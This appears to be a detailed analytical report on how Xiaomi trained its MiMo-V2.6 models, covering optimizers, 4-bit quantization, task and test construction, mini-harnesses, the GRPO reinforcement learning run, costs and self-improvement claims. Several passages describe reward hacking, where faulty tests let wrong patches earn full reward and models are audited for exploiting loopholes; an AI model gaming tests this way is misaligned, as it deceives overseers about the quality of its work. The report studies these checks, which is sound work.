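During mid-training, Xiaomi also replaced the optimizer, the procedure that sets how much each parameter changes after a batch of examples. Pre-training used AdamW, the usual choice, which adjusts each parameter separately based on the size and consistency of its recent gradients.

Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each matrix of parameters as a whole. An update combines independent directions, some much stronger than others. Muon keeps the directions but gives them all nearly the same strength, replacing an update *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, with approximately *UV*ᵀ. A weak but useful direction then has nearly as much effect as a dominant one. Moonshot had already used Muon to pre-train Kimi K2, and Z.ai had used it for GLM-4.5.

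Xiaomi switched from AdamW to Muon because its reinforcement learning batches were so large. A batch of 25,088 attempts gives a more accurate signal than a small one, but doubling the batch doesn't double the progress. In Xiaomi's early experiments, AdamW gained less and less as batches grew. Studies of pre-training had found that Muon holds up better with large batches. Xiaomi did not publish its own experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much the switch helped.

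Muown (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) is a variant of Muon designed to prevent a problem that can make training unstable. When Lion, Hübler and colleagues trained models with Muon, the weight matrices amplified their inputs more and more. They traced this to some of the matrices' rows, which kept getting longer, and it stopped when they held the row lengths fixed. Muown therefore uses Muon to update each row's direction and an Adam-style rule to update its length. It gave better predictions than Muon and AdamW in models of 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and was less sensitive to the choice of settings.

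Pro is almost 400 times larger than the biggest of those models, so Xiaomi's run shows that Muown can work at a trillion parameters. Xiaomi applied the optimizer only to the matrices inside the layers and kept AdamW for the router and for the parts that convert tokens to numbers and back.

Switching optimizers partway through training can hurt a model's performance. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which Meta had pre-trained with AdamW, on mathematics. The model solved 61.7% of the test problems when they stayed with Adam and 57.4% when they switched to Muon. They found signs that switching damages what the model already knows. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports the same disadvantage in models with 60 million parameters, regardless of the amount of pre-training data.

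Xiaomi acknowledges the risk but says it saw no loss spike (a sudden jump in prediction errors) during mid-training. That rules out a breakdown, but the models in these experiments got worse without breaking down. Xiaomi doesn't report a second mid-training run with AdamW, which would be the proper check but very expensive at this size. V2.6-Pro's strong results suggest that any damage was small or that later training repaired it, but they don't show that Muown was the better choice.

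### Training with 4-bit numbers

Xiaomi also prepared the model to work with numbers stored at very low precision, in a format called MXFP4. The format uses four bits per number, so it has only 16 codes, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every group of 32 numbers shares a scale factor, so the same codes can represent very small or very large values.

Rounding a finished model this coarsely can damage it. In quantization-aware training, the software rounds the parameters while the model is learning, so that the model can adapt to the rounding errors. The software also keeps a precise copy of the parameters, because most updates are too small to change a rounded number. Suppose a parameter is 2.4, which rounds to 2, and each update adds 0.001. If the software stored only the rounded value, it would stay at 2. In the precise copy the updates add up,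 and after a little more than 100 of them the parameter passes 2.5 and rounds to 3.

Using 4-bit experts helped Xiaomi most in reinforcement learning, where the model generates tens of thousands of long attempts at every step. Text generation is often limited by how fast the hardware can read parameters from memory, and 4-bit experts take up about a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones. Xiaomi rounds the experts both in the software that generates the attempts and in the software that trains the model on them, because otherwise training would correct a slightly different model from the one that produced them.

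Storing Pro's experts in MXFP4 also makes the model smaller to download. They take up about 530 gigabytes, compared with 2,000 in a 16-bit format. On release day, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face listed Pro at 524 billion parameters and Flash at 159 billion. These are about half the real numbers, most likely because the site counted each pair of 4-bit values as one.

Xiaomi does not compare the 4-bit model with an unrounded version, so the drop in quality is unknown. Other experiments suggest that it can be small. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026), the final loss of a 16-billion-parameter model was 0.61% higher with MXFP4 than with 16-bit numbers, compared with 0.29% higher with 8-bit numbers. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) warns that a method that keeps 4-bit training stable for one model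 may fail for another. That study used 4-bit numbers for the training calculations themselves, which is harder than rounding stored parameters.

### What Xiaomi leaves out about the data

As with text, Xiaomi names only broad kinds of image and sound data. The image data include captions, scanned text and screenshots of software, while the sound data consist of transcribed speech, recordings interleaved with text, and described audio. Xiaomi gives no shares for these categories or for different languages. It disclosed more about MiMo-V2-Flash, publishing the size of each text stage and the share of synthetic reasoning data. But for that model, the European Open Source AI Index found no datasheet, the standard document on where training data comes from and how the developer selected it.

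V2.6's training data also has no published cut-off date, so users can't tell when the model's knowledge ends, and outsiders can't check whether the data included questions from public benchmarks.

Xiaomi discloses least about mid-training. It doesn't say how many tokens this stage used, or whether the agent trajectories came from MiMo, other companies' models or people. The release-day collection contained only the finished models, whereas for V2.5-Pro Xiaomi had also published the base model, the version from before the final training stages. Without a base model for V2.6, other researchers can't measure how much mid-training and reinforcement learning each contributed.

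## Coding and office tasks used in training

About two thirds of the tasks in the reinforcement learning run were coding tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* gives the share of each kind of task, and the last column below is each share multiplied by the 1,568 tasks in a step.

| Kind of task | Share | Tasks per step |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, including programming-contest problems | 68% | 1,066 |
| Visual design | 13% | 204 |
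| General tool use, such as office work | 12% | 188 |
| Cybersecurity | 4% | 63 |
| Context following | 3% | 47 |

A computer can easily check code by running it, which is probably why coding makes up so much of the mix. The visual tasks included websites and 3D scenes, and in the cybersecurity tasks the model had to reproduce known software flaws. "Context following" presumably means keeping to instructions and facts from earlier in a long session.

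The shares are percentages of tasks, not of computing effort. The average length of an attempt varied by a factor of 90 across the 25 task sources that Xiaomi profiled, so general tool use, at 12% of tasks, could have taken much more or much less than 12% of the computing effort.

### Turning software into tasks

Some coding tasks came from pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are changes that developers propose to a project's code. The developer's change served as the reference patch, a known correct solution. Pull requests often linked to an issue, in which a user described the problem. If the issue was complete enough, it became the task description. Otherwise, a language model wrote a description from the patch and was told not to reveal how the developer had solved the problem.

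Xiaomi's employees also contributed requests from their own work, such as to add features, find bugs or reorganize code. Agents wrote the tests for these tasks. Other tasks start from a detailed specification with many constraints. For the longest tasks, agents kept adding requirements and connections between parts of a program, so that a solution needed many coordinated changes. Xiaomi also used filtered tasks from public collections and commercial vendors. It doesn't say how many tasks came from each source.

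Much working code has no useful issue or pull request attached. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi makes tasks from the code alone. An agent looks for a feature with visible effects, removes the code behind it, and adjusts the rest of the project so that it is still a sensible starting point. The agent also writes a description of what the feature should do.

The tests come from running the original program and recording its behavior. An agent then removes any requirement that the description doesn't support. For example, a test may require a certain type of error, but not the exact wording of the error message. In one training attempt, the model read the code that used the missing feature, wrote a filter for hidden files, and tried it on a file named ".secret.csv" with the relevant option on and off.

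This method produced 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution changes 142 lines, and about two thirds of the solutions involve more than one source file.

### Checking the tests

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior passes the tests, so a faulty test leads the model to learn the wrong behavior. In the calendar example, one test would open an entry with an empty date. This test must fail on the old program and pass after the reference patch is applied. Other tests would check that ordinary dates still work, and they must pass both before and after the patch. For tasks with a reference patch, Xiaomi required the same results in eight reruns, because a test that sometimes fails for no reason would add randomness to the rewards.

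Because a test can give consistent results and still be wrong, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times and gave the attempts to an auditing agent, along with the task description, tests and reference patch. The auditor worked out what a correct solution required, judged each attempt, and compared its verdict with the test result.

One attempt might stop the calendar from crashing by deleting every entry without a date. If the tests only check that the program keeps running, this bad solution passes. Another attempt might repair the program properly but fail because a test checks for the message "No date given", which the task description doesn't mention. In either case, the task is marked for review.

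Such faults are common in public training data. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 coding tasks that had passed the usual before-and-after check. In 5,351 of them, or 30%, a plausible but wrong patch still earned full reward. In another 1,233, the tests required something the description left out. One of the collections it examined, SWE-rebench V2, is also among Xiaomi's sources. Xiaomi says it filtered its public tasks, but doesn't say how many faulty ones it found or how many may remain.

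Liu and colleagues used a more aggressive method than Xiaomi's audit. Their agent deliberately wrote wrong patches to see whether the tests would catch them, while Xiaomi's auditor had only the four attempts and its own reading of the tests. Four attempts are enough to find frequent faults but may miss rare ones. If one attempt in ten contains an error that the tests miss, the chance that the auditor has no example of it among the four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. During training the model makes 16 attempts at the task, and the chance that at least one of them earns an undeserved reward is about 81%.

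Ye and colleagues measured the effect of careful filtering. They trained MiMo-V2.5, the smaller model of the April generation, on four sets of CodeMidas tasks and tested it on DeepSWE and 200 CodeMidas tasks set aside for testing.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | CodeMidas tasks set aside |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
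| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

The model learned about as much from 1,000 filtered tasks as from 8,000 unfiltered ones. The experiment doesn't show which filtering check mattered most, because the unfiltered set lacked several of them, including the removal of leaked answers. Training also increased the number of searches and file reads the model made before its first edit, from 27 to about 40.

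### Building an office task

Companies rarely publish their internal files, so office work has no equivalent of GitHub. Xiaomi therefore had agents build imitation workplaces. A planning agent decides which files, databases and programs a workplace needs, using web searches for realistic details. Other agents then write the files and fill the databases. Xiaomi also collected real files, which it used directly or as examples for new ones.

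Most of the programs are also imitations. They reproduce the operations, output and error messages of real office software but run entirely on local machines, so every attempt can start from the same state and no outside service can fail or change during training. A reviewing agent checks that names, totals and dates agree across all the files, and other agents repair any inconsistencies.

A simulated accounts department might have a folder of supplier invoices, a payments database and an email program. An agent explores this environment and writes a task to suit it, based on a list of common professional tasks. The task could be to find every invoice the company paid twice and draft a refund request to each supplier.

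The agent also writes yes-or-no criteria for judging the result. A program can check some of them, such as whether the model's spreadsheet lists the right invoices, while a language model judges others, such as whether an email explains the mistake clearly. To find vague criteria, Xiaomi has one model judge the same work several times and compares its verdicts with those of other models.

Judges can still agree on a bad criterion, so Xiaomi has stronger and weaker models attempt the task, and a reviewing agent compares their work with the verdicts. The reviewer loosens a criterion that rules out good work, for example by requiring a file name that the task never specified. It also tightens criteria that are too easy to meet, such as one that checks that a refund email exists but not that it went to the right supplier. Some criteria check for damage, such as changes to unrelated records. Xiaomi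 also tests the criteria on fake solutions that look correct but don't do the job.

The process produced thousands of environments. During the run, a version of MiMo-V2.6 from before reinforcement learning did the grading. Running its own grader let Xiaomi keep the scoring stable, but a grader so closely related to the model in training may overlook the same mistakes the model does.

### Why Xiaomi built small harnesses

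A model trained in one harness can perform worse in others. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this in a 30-billion-parameter model in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. After training in a single harness, the model scored 59.8% on a set of general agent tasks in that harness, but averaged only 48.1% in 18 others. After training in a varied set of harnesses, it scored 59.6% in the original harness and averaged 58.6% in the 18 others, none of which it had trained in.

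Xiaomi decided against training on multiple full-scale harnesses, such as its own MiMo Code and OpenAI's Codex, for two reasons. First, these harnesses give the model many instructions that the tests don't check. For example, a harness might tell the model to update a to-do list after every change. If the tests check only the code, a model that ignores the list earns the same reward, so training doesn't teach it to follow the instruction. Second, the harnesses' safeguards and fixed procedures make it harder to tell which of the model's choices led to success.

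The other reason is that the parts of a full-scale harness depend heavily on each other. For example, researchers can't easily change how it shortens a long history without also changing its tools.

Xiaomi instead built what it calls mini-harnesses, which all start from the same simple loop. The instructions, the tools and the handling of long histories can each be swapped, and Xiaomi combined different versions of them for coding, office, visual and cybersecurity tasks. All 16 attempts at a task use the same configuration, so a better set of tools can't make one attempt look better than another.

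Other developers have kept the full-scale harnesses. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes a single training run that mixes attempts made in Anthropic's Claude Code and in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training examples from several outside harnesses that deliberately preserve the harnesses' quirks, such as reminders and helper agents. *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that simplified harnesses create a mismatch between training and use. Its model solved 16.8% of everyday office tasks in Codex after training only in a lightweight harness called ZeroClaw, and 32.5% after training in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together.

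The evidence favors Xiaomi's approach for harnesses that the model has never seen. When Bai and colleagues tested their 30-billion-parameter model in Claude Code, it averaged 41.2% after training in varied simple harnesses and 36.3% after training in OpenClaw alone. They did not compare the simple harnesses with a mixture of several full-scale ones, the alternative that Xiaomi rejected. They also found that, with a smaller model and a fixed amount of training, 18 well-chosen harnesses gave better results than all 243 possible combinations.

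### Results in unseen harnesses

Xiaomi ran DeepSWE in the four mini-harnesses used for training and in three it had kept out of training: Codex, Claude Code and the very simple mini-swe-agent. Scores improved in all three unseen harnesses, from an average of about 50% to 66%, and the gap between seen and unseen harnesses narrowed.

Xiaomi doesn't name which model it used in this test. It may have been V2.6-Flash, whose reported DeepSWE score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 over the main run, while Pro started at 58.4.

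A 16-point gain in unfamiliar harnesses is strong evidence that the model learned more than how to use four particular programs. Xiaomi reports no matching run with only one harness, so the gain doesn't show how much the variety of harnesses contributed. Some of it would probably have appeared anyway, since a model that is better at programming does better with any set of tools. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, for example, training in ZeroClaw alone raised the score in Codex from 12.2% to 16.8%.

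*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study, found almost no transfer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on attempts from four harnesses improved by less than one percentage point in those harnesses and showed no clear gain in a fifth. But the model initially solved only about 6% of the test problems, and it learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts at 183 tasks. MiMo-V2.6 was far stronger and kept making new attempts as it improved. The study is therefore weak evidence against Xiaomi's method, though it shows that mixing harnesses doesn't guarantee transfer.

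The choice of harness still matters after such training. In the study by Le and colleagues, the best and worst of the four training harnesses differed by about 7 percentage points, far more than the gain from training. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that its training gains carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, but scores there remained lower than in the original harness.

### How closely the tasks resemble real work

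Tasks built by agents teach skills that are useful elsewhere. After training on the CodeMidas tasks, MiMo-V2.5 improved on all five outside benchmarks that Ye and colleagues tried, including a rise from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Yu and colleagues had agents build 343 office-type tasks, and reinforcement learning on them raised their model's score on MCPAtlas, an outside test of tool use, from 23.6% to 28.1%. However, benchmarks resemble the training tasks in an important way, since both come with clear instructions and a definite method of grading.

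*Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared original coding tasks with versions rebuilt from the same pull requests. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of each set, and the results for individual tasks matched 89.7% of the time. Rebuilding a task therefore needn't make it much easier or harder.

The strongest model in their study solved only 14.6% of 1,000 tasks from 11 private industrial codebases, even with three tries at each. The tasks may have been harder, but models are also pre-trained on a great deal of public code and have no such advantage on private projects. The study came out in July 2026, before V2.6, so how Xiaomi's model would do on the same code is unknown. The requests from Xiaomi's employees may have helped it with this kind of work, depending on how many there were.

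The office tasks probably differ more from real work. Xiaomi's reviewing agent removes conflicting names, totals and dates before the model sees the files. Real office files often include outdated drafts and figures that don't match, and noticing them is often part of the job. An employee can also ask a colleague what an unclear request means. The real files Xiaomi included may bring back some of the disorder, but Xiaomi doesn't say how many there were. A direct check would be to compare the model's results with people's on office jobs they had already completed, but Xiaomi doesn't report one for its training tasks.

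## The reinforcement learning run

Xiaomi trained both V2.6 models on these tasks for only 30 steps, but each step was very large. Each step updated the parameters once, using 25,088 attempts (16 at each of 1,568 tasks) that contained 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens in total, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. A whole run therefore used 81 to 111 billion tokens. Luo gave a lower figure of about 2 billion per step in a post on X during the training, possibly because she counted fewer kinds of token. Pro's pre-training used roughly 300 times as many tokens as its reinforcement learning run.

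### From 16 attempts to one update

Xiaomi used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. In the simplest case, an attempt earns a reward *R* of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Its advantage *A* is its reward minus the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − average of *R*

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The four passes add up to +3 and the twelve failures to −3. The advantages change with the difficulty of the task:

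| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 16 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 of 16 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 of 16 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard task therefore gets strong reinforcement. If all 16 attempts pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from the group, so the software discards it and collects others until it has enough useful ones. Xiaomi's formula doesn't divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek's original version does. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks.

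Every token the model writes in an attempt starts with the same advantage, even though a successful attempt may contain mistakes and a failed one may contain good ideas. Comparing attempts within the group partly corrects this. If the model reran the tests before finishing in all 4 passing attempts and in 3 of the 12 failures, the advantages for that habit add up to 4 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +2.25, so training strengthens it. For a habit that appears in one pass and three failures, they add up to 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.

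The training software adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss:

*L* = −E[ (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₜ *r*ᵢₜ *M*ᵢₜ *A*ᵢ log πᵢₜ ]

- E is the average over tasks.
- *N* is the number of tokens in all 16 attempts at a task.
- πᵢₜ is the probability that the current model gives to token *t* of attempt *i*.
- *r*ᵢₜ corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the token.
- *M*ᵢₜ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the software ignores it.

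Reducing *L* raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. Only tokens the model generated count toward *L*, so it doesn't learn to imitate error messages or the contents of files it opens. Xiaomi also adjusts many of the rewards and advantages for the quality and length of the work.

Dividing by *N* gives every task the same weight. If the software averaged over all tokens in the batch instead, a task with 500,000-token attempts would count 50 times as much as one with 10,000-token attempts. Xiaomi found that equal weights kept the model's answers from growing too quickly.

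### Quick and slow tasks in one batch

Some attempts take five minutes and others several hours, according to 新智元. If the system waited for the slowest attempt before each update, many of its GPUs would sit idle. Xiaomi therefore runs generation, grading and training asynchronously, so that no part has to wait for all the others to finish. Once the software has collected a full batch, it interrupts the attempts still in progress, and the updated model continues them in the next round.

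When an update interrupts an unfinished attempt, the new version of the model has to process the attempt's whole history again, because the key-value cache was computed with the old parameters. That history may already be 100,000 tokens long. The reprocessing happens once per update, which favors a few large updates over many small ones.

One attempt can also contain passages from several versions of the model. Xiaomi set the "staleness" to 4, which normally means an attempt can be up to four updates behind.

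Mixing quick and slow tasks can also make training unstable. MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, explains that if the software takes whichever attempts finish first, short, easy tasks fill the early batches and hard ones pile up in the later ones. Taking the attempts strictly in order avoids this, but then one slow attempt can hold up the rest.

Xiaomi's scheduler, Sample Mixer, keeps each source of tasks at its planned share of the batch. Average running times differed by a factor of 66 among the 25 sources Xiaomi profiled. The scheduler runs more attempts at once from sources that are slow or often produce unusable groups.

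Suppose two sources must each supply 100 usable groups per step. The quick one takes 10 minutes per group, but only half of its groups are usable, so it has to run 200. The slow one takes 300 minutes per group, and 80% are usable, so it has to run 125. The number of groups each source runs at once should be proportional to the number it has to run multiplied by the minutes each takes. That gives 2,000 for the quick source and 37,500 for the slow one, so the slow source needs about 19 times as many groups running at once.

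Sample Mixer also prioritizes sources that are behind in the current batch. In Xiaomi's simulation with six sources, scheduling based only on these shortfalls made the mix of running attempts swing too much, while ignoring them filled the batch unevenly. Giving the two approaches equal weight worked better.

When a run starts, no attempts are in progress yet, and the short ones finish first. In Xiaomi's tests, collecting the first samples took about 1.8 times as long as in continuous operation. The software therefore fills part of the first batch with stored attempts from slow sources, and does the same after a restart.

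Two other measures speed up the attempts themselves. While an agent waits for a tool, such as a long test program, the system moves the agent's cache from GPU memory to ordinary memory, which frees space for other attempts. A small draft model proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check. After Xiaomi fine-tuned the draft model on logs from early reinforcement learning attempts, the main model accepted runs of tokens that were 31.3% longer on average than with the previous method.

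### Limits on the importance ratio

The model changes while attempts are under way, so the software has to correct for the difference between the version that generated a token and the current one. It divides the current model's probability for the token by the older version's, which gives the importance ratio, *r* in the formula. If the old version gave a token a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 30%, the ratio is 3, and the token counts three times as much.

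A very high or very low ratio makes the correction unreliable, and a few such tokens could distort the whole update. At the start of the run, Xiaomi ignored every token with a ratio below 0.2 or above 5. If the current model gave the token in the example a probability of 60%, the ratio would be 6, so *M* would be 0.

Xiaomi changed these limits during training to control the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy is very low, the model makes almost the same choices every time, so its 16 attempts look alike and there is little to compare. When entropy fell too low, Xiaomi widened the limits for tokens with positive advantages and narrowed them for tokens with negative ones. It did the opposite when entropy rose too high.

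### Replaying the expert choices

The probabilities can differ even if the parameters haven't changed. Xiaomi generates attempts with SGLang and trains the model with Megatron-LM, and the two programs make slightly different rounding errors. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny error can change which experts the router picks. Suppose the experts in eighth and ninth place have scores of 0.0412 and 0.0411. If rounding reverses their order, the token passes through a different expert in training, and its probability may change noticeably.

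R3 (Rollout Routing Replay), a method that Luo and several colleagues published in 2025, prevents this. The software records which experts processed each token during generation and makes the training program use the same ones. Pro requires 552 of these choices per token, and at two bytes per choice, a single step produces 3 to 4 terabytes of records. Xiaomi says they hardly slow the run because they are transferred in the background.

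Xiaomi also recorded which tokens the model was choosing from. During generation, the model typically chose among the most likely tokens that together had a probability of 97%, usually fewer than five. The software then scaled their probabilities to add up to 100%, so a 60% probability became about 62%. The training program applied the same scaling, because otherwise many of the ratios would have been slightly wrong.

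### Freezing the router

R3 keeps generation and training in agreement, but it doesn't stop the router from getting worse over time. Xiaomi compared two reinforcement learning runs of Pro that differed only in whether training could change the router, and measured how evenly each run spread tokens over the 384 experts in layer 9.

| Measure in layer 9 | Trainable router, start | Trainable router, step 20 | Frozen router |
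|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with less than a tenth of the average load | 0.5% | 22% | About 1% |
| Load of the busiest expert, compared with the average | 6 times | 16 times | About 5.5 times |
| Variation in load (standard deviation divided by the average) | 0.78 | 2.0 | About 0.7 |

With a trainable router, the number of nearly unused experts in that layer rose from about 2 to about 84. This wastes part of the model. It also slows computation, because the experts sit on different GPUs and each layer has to wait for the busiest GPU.

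To find the cause, Xiaomi took the model from step 20 and restored only the router's original parameters. The load became almost as even as before, so changes to the router had caused the imbalance and the experts were undamaged. The benchmark scores did not change, so the router's 20 steps of training had brought no measurable benefit, and Xiaomi lost little by freezing it for the main run.

Xiaomi reports the loads for only one layer and one pair of runs, but the test with the restored router is still strong evidence because it changed only the router. If the router has the usual single matrix per layer, it contains about 163 million parameters, or 0.016% of the model's total.

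### What went wrong during the run

Hardware and software failures interrupted both runs. Most of the infrastructure failures were double-bit errors in GPU memory, which the hardware can detect but not repair. Pro also had to restart after step 14, when the grader became unreachable over the network. Flash stopped between steps 15 and 16 because a failure in Kubernetes, the software that manages the machines, crashed the environments for the cybersecurity tasks.

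Some failures occurred because the scheduler mispredicted how long attempts would be. Short attempts finished first after a start, so the scheduler underestimated how long the rest would be, and the system ran out of memory. Xiaomi improved the estimates, but they were wrong again when one harness produced attempts less than half as long as those from the other harnesses on the same coding tasks.

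Freezing the router also left some imbalances. In one small part of a batch, the hardware holding one share of the experts received more than 30 times the average number of tokens and ran out of memory, even though the batch as a whole was fairly even. Xiaomi changed how it divided the work among the GPUs to leave room for such peaks. Late in Flash's run, the attempts had become so long that preparing them for training used up the main memory of individual machines.

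A crash could also teach the model the wrong lesson if the software counted the lost attempt as a failure. Xiaomi's training software has rules to recognize infrastructure faults and exclude them from the update.

### What the run cost

Spread over 752,640 trajectories per run, the final bills of about $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash come to about $3.50 and $1.13 per trajectory. The difference roughly matches the number of active parameters, 42 billion against 15 billion. Xiaomi divides Pro's bill into three parts:

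| Part of Pro's run | Share | Total | Per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the attempts | 43.8% | $1.15 million | $1.52 |
| Training on them | 43.5% | $1.14 million | $1.51 |
| Grading | 12.7% | $0.33 million | $0.44 |

Per trajectory, generating the attempts cost more than ten times the $0.13 that customers pay for an average Intelligence Index task. The training tasks were probably longer, and the bill presumably includes the groups the software discarded. Xiaomi's count of trajectories covers only those it used for training, so the average cost of all attempts must have been lower than $3.50.

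新智元 reports that Xiaomi used 4,000 GPUs. If that figure covers both runs, the $30,900 an hour on the live page comes to about $7.70 per GPU-hour. Electricity for one GPU costs far less, so Xiaomi probably included the cost of buying or renting the machines.

The figure covers only the run itself. It leaves out pre-training, mid-training, the short round of training on example solutions, and the distillation that followed, as well as salaries, building and checking the tasks, and earlier experiments. The test with the trainable router alone lasted at least 20 steps. If its batches were as large as the main run's, 20 steps would have cost about $1.75 million at that run's average cost per step.

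Xiaomi lists no separate cost for ordinary processors. Their cost may be included in the cost of making the attempts, or missing from the total. *ARL-Tangram* (2026), a paper on Xiaomi's MiMo site, points out that training agents takes a lot of hardware outside the main cluster, including processors that run the model's code.

### How much of the improvement the run explains

During the run, Pro's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. After $850,000 of reinforcement learning, Flash scored higher than Pro had at the start. Both models also improved on AutomationBench and on Xiaomi's own test of visual coding, though the scores fluctuated.

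These gains are good evidence that the run worked, because Xiaomi tested each model before and after it and DeepSWE was not part of the training. 新智元 reports that the average pass rate on the training tasks rose by 25% for one model and 12% for the other, apparently Flash and Pro respectively. Their DeepSWE scores rose by 35% and 24% in relative terms, so the models had not simply memorized the training tasks. They used more tokens per task as their scores rose, so part of the gain came from working longer.

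The run accounts for only 14.2 of the 53.6 points that V2.6-Pro gained over the previous generation, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scored 19.0. Most of the rest probably came from mid-training. 新智元 omits mid-training when it attributes the leap to a "post-training revolution" on an unchanged pre-trained base.

This conclusion depends on whether V2.5-Pro's 19.0 is comparable to the two scores from the run. Xiaomi used version 1.1 of DeepSWE for all three. The scores from the run are averages of three attempts per task, but Xiaomi doesn't give the number of attempts or the harness for V2.5-Pro. An unfamiliar harness could have lowered its score.

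Most of the gain almost certainly came before the run, though the share could be well below the 73% that the published scores imply. For the run to account for half of the improvement, V2.5-Pro would have had to score 44.2 under the same conditions, 25 points more than Xiaomi reports. In Xiaomi's test of Qwen3.5-9B, the best and worst of seven harnesses differed by 24 points, but that was on another benchmark and mostly because of one bad harness. Ye and colleagues also measured only 10.0% on DeepSWE for the smaller MiMo-V2.5 before they trained it further.

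Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly to the earlier gain. Mid-training used recorded agent trajectories, and if they came from models already trained with reinforcement learning, V2.6 also learned from the results of that training.

No one has published the same comparison for the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis tested the released models, which Xiaomi labels "RL" on Hugging Face, but not the pre-run versions. The run's share of the 20-point gain on the index could be larger or smaller than its share on DeepSWE.

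### Was it the largest run among open models?

Luo wrote in her essay that the run was very likely the largest single one in the open-source world. This is plausible if "largest" refers to cost or tokens per step. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes an earlier open-weight model with 45.9 billion active parameters, slightly more than Pro has. MiniMax put the rental cost of its reinforcement learning at about $535,000, a fifth of the cost of Pro's run.

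Xiaomi was not the first to use reinforcement learning on a model this big. *Ring-Zero* (Zhou, 2026) had already used it in July to train a trillion-parameter model without any human-written example solutions. That work concentrated on mathematical reasoning, which normally needs no long sessions with tools, so each attempt probably took much less compute than one in V2.6's run. V2.6's run had few updates compared with those of some developers, who train for thousands of steps with smaller batches.

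Many developers of open-weight models don't publish what they spend on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba could have done a larger run without announcing it, so Luo's "very likely" is too strong for the public evidence. Her claim that V2.6 involved more research innovation and harder engineering than R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in 2025, is a matter of opinion.

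The word "single" also matters, because the reinforcement learning for MiniMax's M4, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters released in December 2026, may well have been larger in total than Xiaomi's run. According to 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, MiniMax trained specialists in 28 separate reinforcement learning tracks, covering at least seven fields, and then combined their skills by distillation.

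MiniMax's approach is close to the one Xiaomi used for V2.5-Pro and dropped for V2.6. Separate tracks can run in parallel, and tasks in one field don't interfere with those in another. A mixed run avoids merging dozens of specialists, and skills from one field may help in others. The mixed run worked for Xiaomi, which sums it up as "You Only RL Once", but the company has not published a comparison of the two approaches at equal cost, so it is unclear whether the mixed run was the better choice.

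### The self-improvement claim

Xiaomi presents V2.6 as a practical step toward recursive self-improvement. The term usually means that AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop still better ones. Xiaomi defines it more loosely, as models expanding their abilities through continued exploration and feedback, which would include almost any successful reinforcement learning.

Models did do a large part of the work behind V2.6:

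| Part of the training | Work by models | Work by people |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | Wrote many of the descriptions and tests, removed features for the model to rebuild, audited the results | Wrote most of the original software, contributed requests from their jobs |
| Office tasks | Built imitation workplaces and programs, wrote the tasks and criteria | Produced the real files that Xiaomi included |
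| Attempts | Made all of them | – |
| Grading | Judged office work, compared solutions to coding tasks | Designed the grading system |
| Defenses against cheating | Searched the environments for leaked answers and other loopholes | Designed the safeguards |
| Training method | None reported | Chose the objective, optimizer and mix of tasks; froze the router |
| Repairs during the run | None reported | Fixed the software and restarted the runs |

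Many of the tasks came from human programmers' changes to real software, and the cybersecurity tasks came from flaws that people had confirmed by hand. People at Xiaomi also solved the problems that could have ended the run, such as the drifting router (see the people column in the last two rows of the table). 新智元 therefore goes too far when it describes the process as a closed loop in which the model learns without being fed by people.

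The loop was incomplete in another way, because the grader for the office tasks stayed fixed while the model in training improved.

Xiaomi could test the stronger claim, that one generation's gains help improve the next, by training two versions of V2.6's successor. V2.6 would build the tasks and grade the attempts for one version, and V2.5 would do so for the other. The claim would hold if the version trained with V2.6 improved more. Xiaomi has not published such an experiment.

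## Grading the attempts and preventing reward hacking

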